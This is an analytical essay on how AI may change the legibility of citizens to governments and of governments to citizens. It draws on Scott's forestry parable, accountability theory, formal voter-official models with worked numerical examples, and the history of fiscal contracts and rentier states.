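# How institutions read society and how society reads institutions, before and after AI

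## What it means for a society or an institution to be readable

In the study of government, legibility is how far someone can observe, record, understand and act on what another party is and does. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this use in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about why ambitious state projects fail. He focused on what rulers can learn about the people they rule. Legibility also matters in the other direction, because citizens cannot hold a government to account for conduct they have no way of finding out about. Agencies now use artificial intelligence to sort and assess people, who can also use it to make sense of agencies.

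### Scott's forest

Scott begins with the premodern state, which he says knew very little about its subjects' wealth, their land, where they lived or even who they were. Without that knowledge, an official cannot tax people, draft them into an army or organize a vaccination campaign. He also cannot learn everything, since each village has its own names, measures and customs. So he picks the few facts that serve his purpose and records them in a standard form that lets him compare one place with another. States used surnames, land registers and censuses to do this.

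The book's first worked example is forestry in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765 to 1800. Officials saw the crown's forests mainly as income and wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year. The old method divided a forest into as many plots as there were years in the growth cycle and felled one plot a year, wrongly assuming that all plots yielded the same. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann instead had assistants walk abreast through a sample plot and tag every tree with a nail, using five colors for five sizes of tree. An assistant who set out with, say, 200 red nails and came back with 60 had tagged 140 trees of that size. Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, held at each size, and foresters compiled the results into tables. With the tables and a few checks on the ground, a forester could estimate the timber in a forest he had hardly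 walked through.

Scott thinks the decisive step came next, when the foresters began to change the forest to match their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted in straight rows, often nothing but Norway spruce of a single age. The new forest was easy to count, and unskilled crews could work it by following a few rules. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, made so much money that hardly anyone wanted the mixed woodland back. Then the second crop grew badly. A forestry specialist whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce. According to Scott, the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases. He attributes the decline to the foresters' removal of the litter and dead wood that fed the soil and sheltered the animals that helped to build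 it. Trees of one age also blew down together in storms, and pests that live on spruce had plenty to eat.

The simplification harmed both peasants and foresters. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines at once, but the loss did not appear in the tables because these things had never produced revenue. The foresters lost timber, the one thing they were measuring, because it depended on things they had decided not to measure.

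Scott calls the knowledge that such schemes leave out *mētis*, a Greek word he uses for the practical know-how people gain from long experience of one place or craft. A villager who knows that elm leaves will feed cattle when hay is expensive, or which corner of a wood floods in spring, has mētis. It is hard to put in a table, partly because it holds only locally and partly because the people who have it often could not state it as a rule.

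Scott calls his forest example a parable. It shows how simplification can end badly, but not how often it does. Reviewers complained that he drew his failures from all of history and gave little attention to cases where simplification worked, and Scott grants that a state must simplify to provide some public goods. Also, unlike trees, people know they are being counted, and they can hide, move away or give a false name.

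### What people need to read in an institution

The word "accountability" once referred, like Scott's "legibility", to rulers getting information about their subjects. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, retells a history that traces the word to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed for the Domesday Books. The relation has since almost completely reversed, and today the word mostly means that authorities answer to citizens.

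Bovens defines accountability narrowly. An actor (an official or an agency) must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise starts with a duty to give reasons, followed by debate. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, since without it an institution is only volunteering information. He does not count transparency as accountability either, because an agency can publish files that nobody examines.

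A forum can judge what an agency did only if it can understand what the agency did. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) calls this kind of openness to understanding scrutability and treats it as a precondition of accountability. He describes it as something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. It requires that outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision, and that they know which official or body is responsible for it. An agency can meet one requirement without the other. It can publish a thorough explanation of a decision that no one in particular takes responsibility for, or a minister can accept the blame for a decision that nobody is able to explain.

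An outsider can usefully read an institution only if a record exists and she can get it, understand it, and act on it.

The first step fails when there is no record to demand, as when officials settle a matter by telephone and keep no note, or when an agency updates its software and does not keep the version that made last month's decisions.

The two directions of reading differ most plainly in access to information. States routinely collect tax records, property registrations and identity documents, while citizens, according to *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026), get comparatively little information about what the state deliberates and does. A citizen who wants a government file usually has to ask for it and wait, whereas the agency seldom has to ask her for information in the same way.

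People can fail to understand an institution even when all its documents are public. Caputo's example is the recent revision of the US air-quality limit for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and ended in a 200-page preamble. Judges struggle too. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air-pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Machine learning adds another difficulty, because officials who owe an explanation may not have one. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) points out that the internal logic of a complex model is opaque even to trained administrators.

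People disagree about how much understanding accountability requires. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) holds that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only if it stops citizens from assessing whether the decision is acceptable. They might be able to assess it from a track record. Few voters could reconstruct a central bank's reasoning, yet people routinely evaluate central banks by comparing results with what would plausibly have happened otherwise. A track record is more useful to a voter than to someone with a single refused claim. Even if a system is right 95 times in 100, she cannot tell from that record whether her refusal was one of the five errors.

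The step of acting fails when people know what an institution is doing and cannot change it. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) analyzed 22 documents about three American cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, a police surveillance program in Detroit, and Oakland's law on police surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record public input in forms they can count, such as attendance and coded feedback, and that the demand not to deploy a system at all tends to drop out, much as details dropped out of the forester's table. Oakland partly escaped this pattern. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their variety, so the study cannot show how common the pattern is. Bovens also distinguishes public consultation before a decision from accountability after it, though a complaint that an agency files and ignores is no use in either.

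Each step depends on the one before, so if four in five people got through each step, and failures were independent, only about 41 in 100 would get through all four. That would be a poor result if every citizen had to do it alone, but usually one reporter or auditor who gets through can read on behalf of everyone else. This is why Bovens's definition refers to a forum rather than the public at large.

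### One claimant, in both directions

Pandey and Saxena note that US public agencies use AI systems to decide whether families receive food assistance. As an invented example, suppose one such agency scores claimants for the risk that it is overpaying them.

Ana cleans offices, her hours change every week, and her nephew sleeps at her flat four nights out of seven. To get help, she must fill in a form for the agency's records. The form asks for her monthly income and household size, and she lists two people. The agency can also see her employer's payroll reports and the address register, which lists the nephew at his mother's address. A model combines the mismatch with forty other items into a score of 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so her payments stop. The form had no place to record that the nephew stays with her for part of the week, but a caseworker who had visited would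 have known.

Now Ana tries to read the agency. Its letter tells her only that her payments have ended "following a review." The agency may have stored the score but not the version of the model that produced it, or it may have stored both, and the company that sold the model claims them as a trade secret. If she does get the file, she will not be able to tell from "0.81" and a list of forty-one variables that her address led to the decision. Even if a legal-aid lawyer works that out, the appeal takes five months, and Ana needs the money for this month's rent.

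Ana knows the fact that would correct the agency's mistake, but she will only think to supply it if she learns what the agency got wrong. An agency that people cannot read therefore goes on misreading them for longer. The agency could also fix the error by collecting more data, such as school records, which might show that the nephew gives Ana's address. That would restore her payments, but it would leave her more exposed and no better able to object the next time.

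### The two hypotheses and their rival

The worry about AI combines two independent claims. The first is that AI makes people easier to read. Clerks simplified because they could handle only a few standard facts about each person, and AI may remove that limit. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes that language models could be used to read, at scale, the context that standard categories leave out. Scott's forester would then no longer need to plant spruce in rows, because he could inventory the old mixed wood as it stood. Ana might benefit, but people who relied on officials not knowing things would lose. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI to make surveillance larger in scale, more pervasive and more accurate.

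More data does not guarantee an accurate reading, though. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew survey that asked Facebook users about the advertising categories the company had assigned them. Only 13 percent found the categories very accurate and 46 percent somewhat accurate, while 27 percent felt misrepresented and 11 percent had no category. The survey predates current language models, and mistakes matter less in advertising than in a benefits office, so it is more a reason for caution than a forecast.

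The other claim is that AI makes institutions harder to read. People can question a human official, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the workings of AI systems may be too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may itself depend on more AI. They also discuss motive, comparing AI-run states with states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. They reason about where incentives lead and do not measure whether any government has become less readable.

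Caputo's rival hypothesis is that AI will help citizens, courts and legislatures read government. He notes that American government was hard to read long before AI, which the worried account tends to skip. Since Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a railroad regulator, in 1887, agencies have grown more expert and their overseers have struggled to keep up. Earlier technologies produced more records, which scarce human experts then had to read. General-purpose AI could do some of that reading by explaining technical material in plain terms and finding the assumptions behind a conclusion. Caputo says it is uncertain whether the technology will develop in that way, whether politics will allow it, and whether agencies and courts could carry it out well.

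The rival hypothesis and the second claim can both be true because they concern different steps. Software that explains a 200-page preamble helps people understand it, but does not provide a record that an agency never made or will not release. A claimant who fully understands her refusal still needs someone with the power to reverse it. Even if both sides become easier to read, agencies may gain faster than citizens do.

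### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | What voters and officials would do under stated assumptions, for instance if voters saw results but not reasons | Whether the assumptions hold anywhere |
| History | What followed when states learned to read people, or when citizens got the books opened | What AI changes; no one can rerun a century without the census |
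| Cross-country statistics | Whether states that know more about their people also disclose more | Which of the two, if either, causes the other |
| Field experiments | Whether information changes what citizens or officials do, since chance decides who receives it | Whether the effect travels beyond that place and time |
| Laboratory tests | What AI can infer about a person from given data, or how well it explains a document | Whether any agency or citizen uses it that way |
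| Observation of deployed systems | What agencies do with AI in daily work | Whatever the operator keeps from outside observers |
| Case reports | At which step reading failed for a particular person | How often it fails |
| Audits of disclosure rules | Whether records exist and the public can get them | Whether anyone understands them or can act on them |

The two claims are not equally easy to test. Researchers can check in a laboratory whether a model infers someone's income from her messages. It is harder to find evidence that an institution is hard to read, because the people affected may not know what happened to them. If Ana never learns that a score stopped her payments, she won't complain, no journalist will hear about it, and her case won't appear in any data. A country with few reported failures may therefore have good systems, or its failures may go unreported. Scandals may be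 best known in the countries where the press is persistent and courts can order an agency to hand over its files.

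## Formal models of voters who cannot see what officials do

Most voters will never see a file like Ana's. They still have some control over the minister responsible for her agency, because they can see roughly how things are going and can vote for someone else. Political scientists use mathematical models to work out how much control that gives them. In these models an official is an agent who acts on behalf of citizens, the principal. The official knows things about her own work that voters do not, which is called an information asymmetry, and she would rather not work harder than she has to.

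### Judging officials by results

Later work still starts from the model in Ferejohn (1986), *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. He left out campaign promises because nothing forces politicians to keep them. He assumed that all politicians have the same abilities and motives, so voters gain nothing by looking for a better one. Their only problem is getting whoever is in office to make an effort.

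In each term the official first sees the circumstances she faces, such as the state of the world economy, and then decides how much effort to put in. Voters see only the result, which is circumstances multiplied by effort, so they cannot tell whether a good year came from hard work or luck. They re-elect her if the result reaches a threshold, and otherwise they replace her with an identical challenger. The official never does more than the threshold requires, and if reaching it would take more effort than the office is worth to her, she does nothing and accepts defeat. Voters therefore do best with a threshold high enough to make her work but not so high that she gives up too often.

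A small example shows how much voters lose from this. Let θ (theta) stand for circumstances, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each unit of effort lowers the official's payoff by 1, and keeping office raises it by 1, so she will put in at most one unit. The best result she can produce is then θ. If voters can see θ, they demand exactly that and get 0.5 on average.

Now suppose that voters see only the result and set a threshold K. To reach it, the official needs K/θ units of effort, which is worth her while only if θ is at least K. That happens with probability 1 − K, so voters get K(1 − K) on average. Their best threshold is 0.5, which the official meets half the time, so their average falls to 0.25. They lose in two ways. When θ is 0.4, the official could produce 0.4, but she produces nothing because 0.4 would not save her job. When θ is 1, voters cannot tell that she reached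 the threshold with half the effort she would have been willing to make.

In an intermediate case, voters learn θ with probability q, and the official knows in advance whether they will. Voters get 0.5 when they learn θ and 0.25 when they do not, for an average of 0.5q + 0.25(1 − q).

| Who sees θ | What voters demand | How often she keeps office | Voters' average result | Official's average gain, after the cost of effort |
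|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | Half the time | 0.25 | 0 |
| The official only | 0.5 | Half the time | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| The official, and voters with q = 0.2 | θ if they see it, otherwise 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| The official, and voters with q = 0.6 | θ if they see it, otherwise 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| The official and voters | θ | Always | 0.50 | 0 |

In the top two rows, the official learns to read society better while voters learn nothing new. When she must choose her effort without seeing θ, voters can get half a unit of effort out of her. Once she can see θ, she works only when it is worth it to her, and the whole benefit of the new information goes to her. Voters get 0.25 in both cases only because of the numbers chosen here, but the official's gain illustrates Ferejohn's general point that the larger an official's informational advantage, the more she can get out of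 holding office.

AI could move q in either direction. Voters need θ to judge what a diligent agency would have achieved that year, and a newspaper could raise q by using AI to estimate this from a comparison of the agency's caseload and budget with local economic figures. But q falls if an agency hands decisions to an AI system and nobody stores the system's inputs, because then no one can reconstruct what the agency was dealing with.

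It also matters whether the official knows when someone will check. If she must choose her effort before finding out whether voters will learn θ, voters can get about 0.47 at q = 0.6 and 0.34 at q = 0.2. The possibility of exposure makes her work harder even in terms when nobody checks, so unannounced audits do more good than scheduled ones.

The example holds the value of office fixed at 1. In Ferejohn's full model, that value depends partly on future terms, so office is worth less if voters intend to be strict later. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, showed that Ferejohn overlooked this when he concluded that voters should keep the same threshold forever. Voters do better by becoming more lenient, since the prospect of easier elections later makes an official work harder now. With θ uniform and no return to office after a defeat,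 the official meets the first threshold half the time, as in the example, and later ones up to about 68 percent of the time. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, in *Political accountability under moral hazard*, likewise find that first-term politicians are among the most vulnerable and the hardest-working. Even with the more lenient thresholds, voters do worse than they would if they could see θ.

Ferejohn's result also depends on voters wanting the same thing. If each voter cares only about her own share of what the government provides, the official, who needs only a majority, can satisfy the voters who ask for least. Anyone who asks for more than the others gets nothing, so voters undercut one another until they all ask for nothing and the official makes no effort. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the official by the total she provides instead of their own share, though he leaves open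 how they would come to agree on that. In practice, an official can play voters off against each other only if she knows how little each group will settle for and can direct benefits accordingly. A government that knows more about its population can do this more easily, even if voters see results as clearly as before.

### Why an official might choose to be seen

Ferejohn (1999), in *Accountability and Authority*, explained why an official might want voters to see more of what she does, even though the official in the models so far has only gained from their ignorance. As Alt and Lowry (2010) describe the model in *Transparency and Accountability*, a politician first commits to some level of transparency. Voters then decide how much to invest in the government, and her rewards grow with its size. Next she acts, and the cost of providing public services turns out to be high or low. Voters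 see the services. If they have decided to monitor her conduct, they also see a signal of what she did, which is clearer the more transparent she has chosen to be. Finally, they keep or replace her.

The politician chooses at least some transparency, because voters entrust a larger budget to someone they can check. In an invented example, a politician who can keep 20 percent of a hidden budget of 10 gets 2, while one who can keep only 5 percent of an open budget of 50 gets 2.5. Alt and Lowry show that her chance of re-election also rises with transparency, if voters judge her by her actions rather than by outcomes. They then looked for related patterns in US state budgets.

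The argument depends on voters being able to withhold something the government wants. A government that can raise money whether or not its citizens trust it has much less to gain from being transparent. The politician must also be able to keep her promise of openness, and AI may make that harder. An agency can promise to explain its decisions, but if the company that supplies its model can refuse to disclose how the model works, the agency may be unable to keep that promise, and voters have no reason to reward it.

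Some politicians may prefer to hide lobbying from voters. *The Case for Lobbying Transparency* (Zerbini 2026) models a politician who decides whether voters can see that an interest group has lobbied her. If lobbying is common, a competent politician who is ahead of her rivals wants voters to know when she has not been lobbied. If lobbying is rare, a competent politician who is behind wants voters to know when she has been. Other politicians may have no such reason to favor transparency, and Zerbini suggests that this is why some countries still lack the disclosure rules that voters ask for.

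### When watching makes officials worse

In both of Ferejohn's models, voters know what good conduct is, since more effort is always better. Often voters do not know, which is why they employ an expert. Prat (2005), in *The wrong kind of transparency*, separates information about the consequences of an agent's action from information about the action itself. Only information about the action can hurt the principal. An agent who knows her actions are being watched has a reason to ignore what she has privately learned and do what people would expect an able agent to do. According to Prat, this hurts the principal in two ways, because the agent makes worse decisions and it becomes harder to tell whether she is able.

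Fox (2007), in *Government transparency and policymaking*, reaches a similar conclusion about lawmakers whom voters suspect of being ideologues. A lawmaker who cares enough about re-election and expects wide publicity will choose the policy that makes her look unbiased over the one that is best for her constituents. She might choose the better policy if voters could not see her choice.

In an invented case with Zerbini's structure, repairing an old bridge is the right choice 70 percent of the time, and replacing it is right the other 30 percent. Half of all officials are experts who always know which is right, and the others judge correctly 80 percent of the time. Voters see the decision but never learn whether it was right. If all officials follow their own judgment, experts choose repair 70 percent of the time and the others 62 percent. An official who repairs therefore has a 53 percent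 chance of being an expert, and one who replaces has a 44 percent chance. Voters who want experts will favor officials who repair, so a non-expert who thinks the bridge needs replacing has a reason to repair it anyway.

If all the weaker officials always chose repair, only experts would ever choose replacement, and voters would start to favor officials who did. With these numbers, weaker officials in Zerbini's solution choose repair about 21 percent of the time when they judge replacement to be better, which lowers their success rate only from 80 to about 78 percent. If voters simply re-elected everyone who chose repair, the weaker officials would always repair and be right 70 percent of the time.

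In Zerbini's model, officials stop choosing what looks good if voters are likely enough to find out later whether the decision was right. But if an interest group is also lobbying the official, a little more of this information can leave voters worse off, because an official who worries less about looking competent is easier for the group to sway. Voters benefit from knowing that the group had access, because they then know which way the official may have been swayed.

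An AI-run system can easily record officials' actions, for instance by logging every case in which a caseworker overrules a score. A caseworker who has visited Ana and knows about her nephew ought to overrule Ana's score. If the caseworker's superiors see the override but never learn what happened to Ana, the caseworker is safer going along with the score, as they would expect a competent caseworker to do. The log lets managers see more of what the agency does, but it could also remove the human judgment that the agency kept the caseworker for. Prat's distinction suggests that managers should also record how claims turned out, including those the agency refused.

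When politicians differ in ability, getting them to work harder can make it more difficult to tell the good ones from the bad, as Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) show in *Accountability and Information in Elections*. Suppose a weak official produces 2 and a strong one 6 with little effort, but 7 and 8 with great effort. Voters get better results when both work hard, but they can easily mistake a gap of 1 for luck, so they are more likely to keep the weak official. This problem arises only where effort makes up for lack of ability. Where effort adds most to the work of able officials, the gap widens, so voters get better results and can also tell officials apart more easily.

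Information that helps voters choose better politicians can also give bad ones less reason to restrain themselves. Alt and Lowry describe a model by the economist Timothy Besley in which some politicians want only to enrich themselves. When public services are cheap to provide, such a politician can pretend that they are expensive and keep the difference. If voters are likely to learn the true cost, she has less reason to pretend, so she may take as much as she can at once and then lose the election. Voters get rid of her sooner but lose more money in the meantime.

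In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) use the title term for cases in which holding an agent to account makes her less likely to serve her principal. Ferejohn's 1999 chapter also distinguishes public work such as roads and universities, where people usually want their government to respond to their wishes, from the work of judges, where they do not. A decision about one person's benefits is closer to a judge's work, so an agency that became more responsive to voters in general might treat Ana no better, especially if voters dislike people who claim benefits.

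### From the voter to the model

Ferejohn's voters deal with a single official who knows everything relevant. In Ana's case there are more links. Voters elect a government, in which a minister directs the agency. The agency buys a system from a company, which builds the model that scores Ana's claim. The minister is the voters' agent, but she has the same problem with her agency as the voters have with her. She can see how much money it recovered but has to guess how.

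Information about what happened has to pass from the model's records to the company, then to the agency, the minister and the public. If voters learn θ only when all four handovers succeed, and the handovers are independent, each must succeed 88 percent of the time for q to reach 0.6. At 67 percent each, q is 0.2. Voters can avoid some of the handovers if an auditor has the right to inspect the company's records directly.

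At each link, someone sets a target for something she can see. The minister may tell the agency to cut overpayments by a tenth. The agency writes a sum into the company's contract, and the company adjusts the model until it flags claims worth that much. Nobody has a reason to do more than the target requires. When the agency wrongly stops Ana's payments, her lost income counts as a saving at every link, unless someone also counts successful appeals. Even then, the count will leave out people who do not appeal.

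The threat of dismissal also weakens along the chain of delegation. In Ferejohn's model, the threat works only because a challenger is available and the official wants to keep her job. Voters can replace a minister, but an agency may be unable to replace a supplier whose software holds all its case records. An AI model has no job to lose, so dismissal can't discipline it. Someone further up the chain has to answer for what it does, and each person there can blame the next one down.

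AI may make the far end of the chain easier to inspect in one respect. No one has written down the habits of five thousand caseworkers, but an auditor with access to a model can give it test claims that differ in only one detail, such as a nephew's address, and compare the scores. To do this, the auditor needs a stored copy of the version the agency used and a legal right to test it.

### Satisfying impressions

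In these models, voters try to read officials. If officials can also read voters, they learn what voters notice and gain another way to reach the threshold. Fox's lawmaker already chooses what will look right, and she can do so more reliably if she knows what each group of voters believes.

The earlier example can include this. Voters again see only a result and demand 0.5, but the official can now also raise the result they perceive without changing the real one, for instance by publicizing a favorable figure. Each unit of effort she spends this way adds s to the perceived result. If s is below 0.5, she never does this, because reaching the threshold by presentation alone would take more effort than the office is worth to her. Suppose she learns enough about voters to raise s to 0.7. She now does real work only when θ is above 0.7, which is 30 percent of the time, and otherwise relies on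 presentation. The average real result falls from 0.25 to 0.15, yet she wins every election instead of half of them, which would look like evidence that voters were getting what they wanted.

Voters who understand what the official is doing can raise the threshold to just above 0.7, so that she can no longer reach it through presentation alone. They then get about 0.21, still less than before she learned to read them. To get back to 0.25 or more, they need information she does not control, such as an independent auditor's figures.

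Reading voters is also useful to an honest agency. An agency might learn from software that sorts complaints that hundreds of claimants misunderstood the same question about household size, and rewrite the form. Or it might use the same software to identify which complainants are likely to talk to a journalist, and answer only them. Outsiders would need to see how it treated the others to know which it was doing.

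### Direction and size

Only some of these results hold under different assumptions. In the basic example, letting voters see θ can never hurt them, whatever values θ takes, because they could always ignore it and keep their old threshold. How much they gain depends on the numbers; if θ were always close to 1, they could do nearly as well without seeing it.

Giving the official better information can help or harm voters. If θ is either 0.5 or 1 with equal chance, an official who cannot see it has to work at full effort to be safe, and voters average 0.75. Once she can see it, they average at most 0.5. If θ is instead either 0 or 1, the same change doubles their average from 0.25 to 0.5, because she now works at full effort when θ is 1. So the claim that citizens must lose when AI makes officials better informed needs a further premise about the circumstances officials face.

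The models also do not give a value for q, so a researcher would have to measure how often voters learn what an agency was dealing with, and whether that has changed since the agency began to use AI. Ferejohn's model assumes that voters always use what they learn. If real voters do not, the model would give the wrong answer even with a correct value of q. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving voters information about their politicians and observing how they vote.

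## The argument that taxation makes rulers open their books

The politician in Ferejohn's later model opens her books because voters will then trust her with a bigger budget. Kings faced a similar choice long before most of their subjects could vote. They needed money for wars, and the subjects who had money could hide it, send it abroad or pay late. This sometimes led to what political scientists call a fiscal contract, in which taxpayers give the ruler revenue in exchange for information about his government or influence over it.

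### The bargain

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a government in need of revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people it wants to tax, so that they pay more willingly. Citizens who can move their assets more easily can get better terms. A ruler has more reason to please a merchant, who can move his stock to Antwerp, than a farmer, who cannot move his field. Because the model shows how particular private groups can gain control over policy, Bates and Lien present it as an account of democracy's limits as well as its origins.

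Margaret Levi, in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), calls tax payment "quasi-voluntary." The state punishes the evaders it catches, but it cannot catch everyone, so it relies on people who pay because they believe that the ruler keeps his promises and that their neighbors pay too. Open accounts give them a way to check on the ruler. Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) explains why rulers so often had to ask their subjects for money and men. War required more of both than rulers could easily seize, so they conceded rights to get them.

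An invented example shows when a ruler gains from opening his accounts. His citizens have a taxable income of 100 and the tax rate is 30 percent, so they owe him 30. They pay 40 percent of that, or 12, while his accounts are secret, and 70 percent, or 21, if he opens them. Opening the accounts brings in 9 more, but he loses the 5 he had been taking for himself. He is still 4 better off, so he opens them. If the citizens' income then falls to 40, open accounts bring in only 3.6 more, which is less than the 5 he gives up, so he closes them again. Secrecy is better for him whenever their income is below about 56.

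He may also close the books when his citizens are as rich as before:

| Change to the example | Revenue with closed books | Revenue with open books | Gain from opening | Cost to the ruler | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 21 | 9 | 5 | Opens |
| Citizens' income falls to 40 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 5 | Closes |
| Soldiers who cost 3 make people pay 70 percent | 18 | 21 | 3 | 5 | Closes |
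| Tax inspectors know enough to collect 60 percent | 18 | 21 | 3 | 5 | Closes |
| Oil brings in another 100, and secrecy lets him keep 5 of it | 112 | 121 | 9 | 10 | Closes |

Soldiers and well-informed inspectors both get money out of people who do not trust the ruler, so trust can add less. Better information doesn't always reduce the gain from trust, though. If it raised payment to 60 percent with closed books and 90 percent with open ones, opening the books would still bring in 9 more. Oil doesn't change this gain, but it gives the ruler more to steal. He may also care less about an extra 9 when he already has 112.

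This argument assumes that people pay more tax when they can see what the government does. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) cites research on Sweden and the United States in which people tended to obey laws and trust institutions more where rules were clear and consistently applied. Clear rules differ from open accounts, though, and trust may come first and make clear rules easier to pass. Field experiments on taxpayers test the assumption more directly.

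### England before and after 1688

The best-known historical case comes from *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989). When the Stuart kings came to the English throne in 1603, people expected a king to "live on his own," which meant paying for government out of his lands, customs duties and feudal dues. Parliament had little say over how he spent the money. In 1617 the Crown's revenue was £450,000 and its spending £486,000. Kings filled such gaps by selling land, which left them with less income the next year.

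James I and Charles I also demanded loans. In 1617 James borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. When Charles raised another forced loan in 1626, the Crown imprisoned some of the leading people who refused or pressed them into service abroad. Parliament was willing to grant taxes if the king accepted limits on his power. He would not, so it withheld the money and he looked for it elsewhere. In the 1630s new customs duties almost allowed Charles to govern without calling Parliament. The fiscal contract argument predicts this of a ruler who finds income that needs nobody's consent.

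In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters removed James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. Parliament secured the sole right to raise new taxes and limited the Crown's other income. Soon afterward it gained, for the first time, the right to audit how the government had spent its money, and in return it agreed to provide enough tax revenue. By 1697 the government's debt had risen from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, yet the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade and 3 percent in the 1730s.

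North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to believe the government would keep its word. The figures do not show how much the audits contributed, because in the same years Parliament gained a veto over spending, kings lost the power to dismiss judges at will, and the government began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. The audits also did not open the books to everyone. Parliament represented the owners of wealth, and a laborer who paid the new excise duties had no right to inspect the accounts. The minister Jacques Necker went further in France in 1781 by publishing accounts for anyone to read.

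### Rulers who could compel

Some historians doubt that English kings had to bargain. Boucoyannis (2021), in *Taxation and Representative Practice*, contrasts bargaining with "compellence," in which representation begins as an obligation that a strong ruler imposes on his subjects. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, an American association of researchers, likewise traces the English Parliament to the 1200s, when the Crown was strong enough to curb the great lords in their own districts and draw them into national finances. Because the lords had to pay, they wanted a parliament that could monitor the state. The brief contrasts this with modern Greece, where the government is too weak to make the affluent pay, so they can remain indifferent to the public good.

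Obligation and monitoring also went together in England during the Hundred Years' War with France, which began in 1337. According to the historian Gerald Harriss, the English Parliament could not refuse taxes for the common defense, so the Commons tried to limit them to periods of open war and to control how the Crown spent them. The kings of France made similar demands, but taxation there strengthened first local autonomy and then absolute monarchy.

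Under either theory, taxpayers have a reason to read the ruler's books, but the French case shows that they may not get to. A king who can collect taxes without consent loses little by keeping the books closed, unless taxpayers already have an assembly that he cannot ignore. If rulers opened their books because taxpayers could refuse to pay, then any use of AI that makes refusal harder threatens openness. If strong rulers created parliaments by compelling the powerful to attend and pay, then a state that uses AI to tax the rich more effectively may give them more reason to watch it.

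### Rulers who could not see

Rulers also had to deal with their subjects because, like Scott's premodern state, they did not know what those subjects owned. Mökander and Schroeder note that medieval rulers therefore set quotas for towns and villages and left the local nobility to administer them. *No taxation without administration* models a Crown that no institution restrains but that knows little about its subjects' wealth. The Crown learns from revolts that taxes are too high. Revolts are the most credible evidence of this when the rebels are likely to lose, because people who could afford the tax would not take the risk. A Crown that could observe wealth directly would not need this evidence, and it could tax right up to the point at which people would rebel. A less informed Crown would have to leave a margin for error.

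Russia's government used representation to get information it lacked. *Between State and Democracy* (Kienitz 2024) studies the zemstvos, elected local assemblies that Tsar Alexander II introduced in 1864. Landowners had resisted the central state's attempts to collect information and revenue in the provinces because these threatened their local power. The reform gave them seats in assemblies that controlled local taxes and spending, where they competed with representatives of other social classes. In exchange, they had to tax themselves and share what they knew. Kienitz calls this "no representation, without taxation," and argues that it made the state more capable.

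The zemstvos made it easier for the state to understand the provinces and for landowners to understand local budgets. They gave nobody a vote on the national budget, and Russia had no national parliament until 1906. If the state made the offer because it knew too little, a government that can estimate landowners' income from satellite images and bank records has less reason to make one. AI could therefore weaken the fiscal contract even if people go on working and paying taxes as before.

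### Living on oil

In a 1970 study of Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term rentier state for a country that regularly receives large payments from abroad, such as oil revenue. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). The idea is the fiscal contract argument in reverse. A government that does not need its citizens' money has no reason to give them information or influence in exchange for their cooperation, and citizens who pay little tax have less reason to ask where it went. The government can also use part of its income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

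A state that does not answer to its citizens does not necessarily leave them poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to give their citizens free schooling, health care and many public jobs. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are therefore wrong to write in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI, that most citizens of oil states such as these live in abject poverty. Rentier state theory predicts that such states will be generous, because generosity gives people a reason not to complain. A citizen may be comfortable and still have no way to find out how much the government earned from oil or who received it.

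The theory is more doubtful for countries that were democracies before they had oil. Norway had universal suffrage and an income tax when drillers found its first large oil field in 1969, and its voters still change their governments. Its history suggests that a ruler with outside income can more easily withhold rights from people who have never had them than take them away from people who have. But Norway is only one country, and researchers still argue over the statistics on oil and democracy.

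### Living on AI

Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-run states with oil states, starting from taxes on work. Around 60 percent of US national income goes to labor, and most governments rely heavily on taxing their citizens. If AI systems do much of the work, governments will tax the profits from AI and have less reason to invest in educating people or to support the conditions that make them productive. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the comparison to companies, which would also lose their incentive to invest in people.

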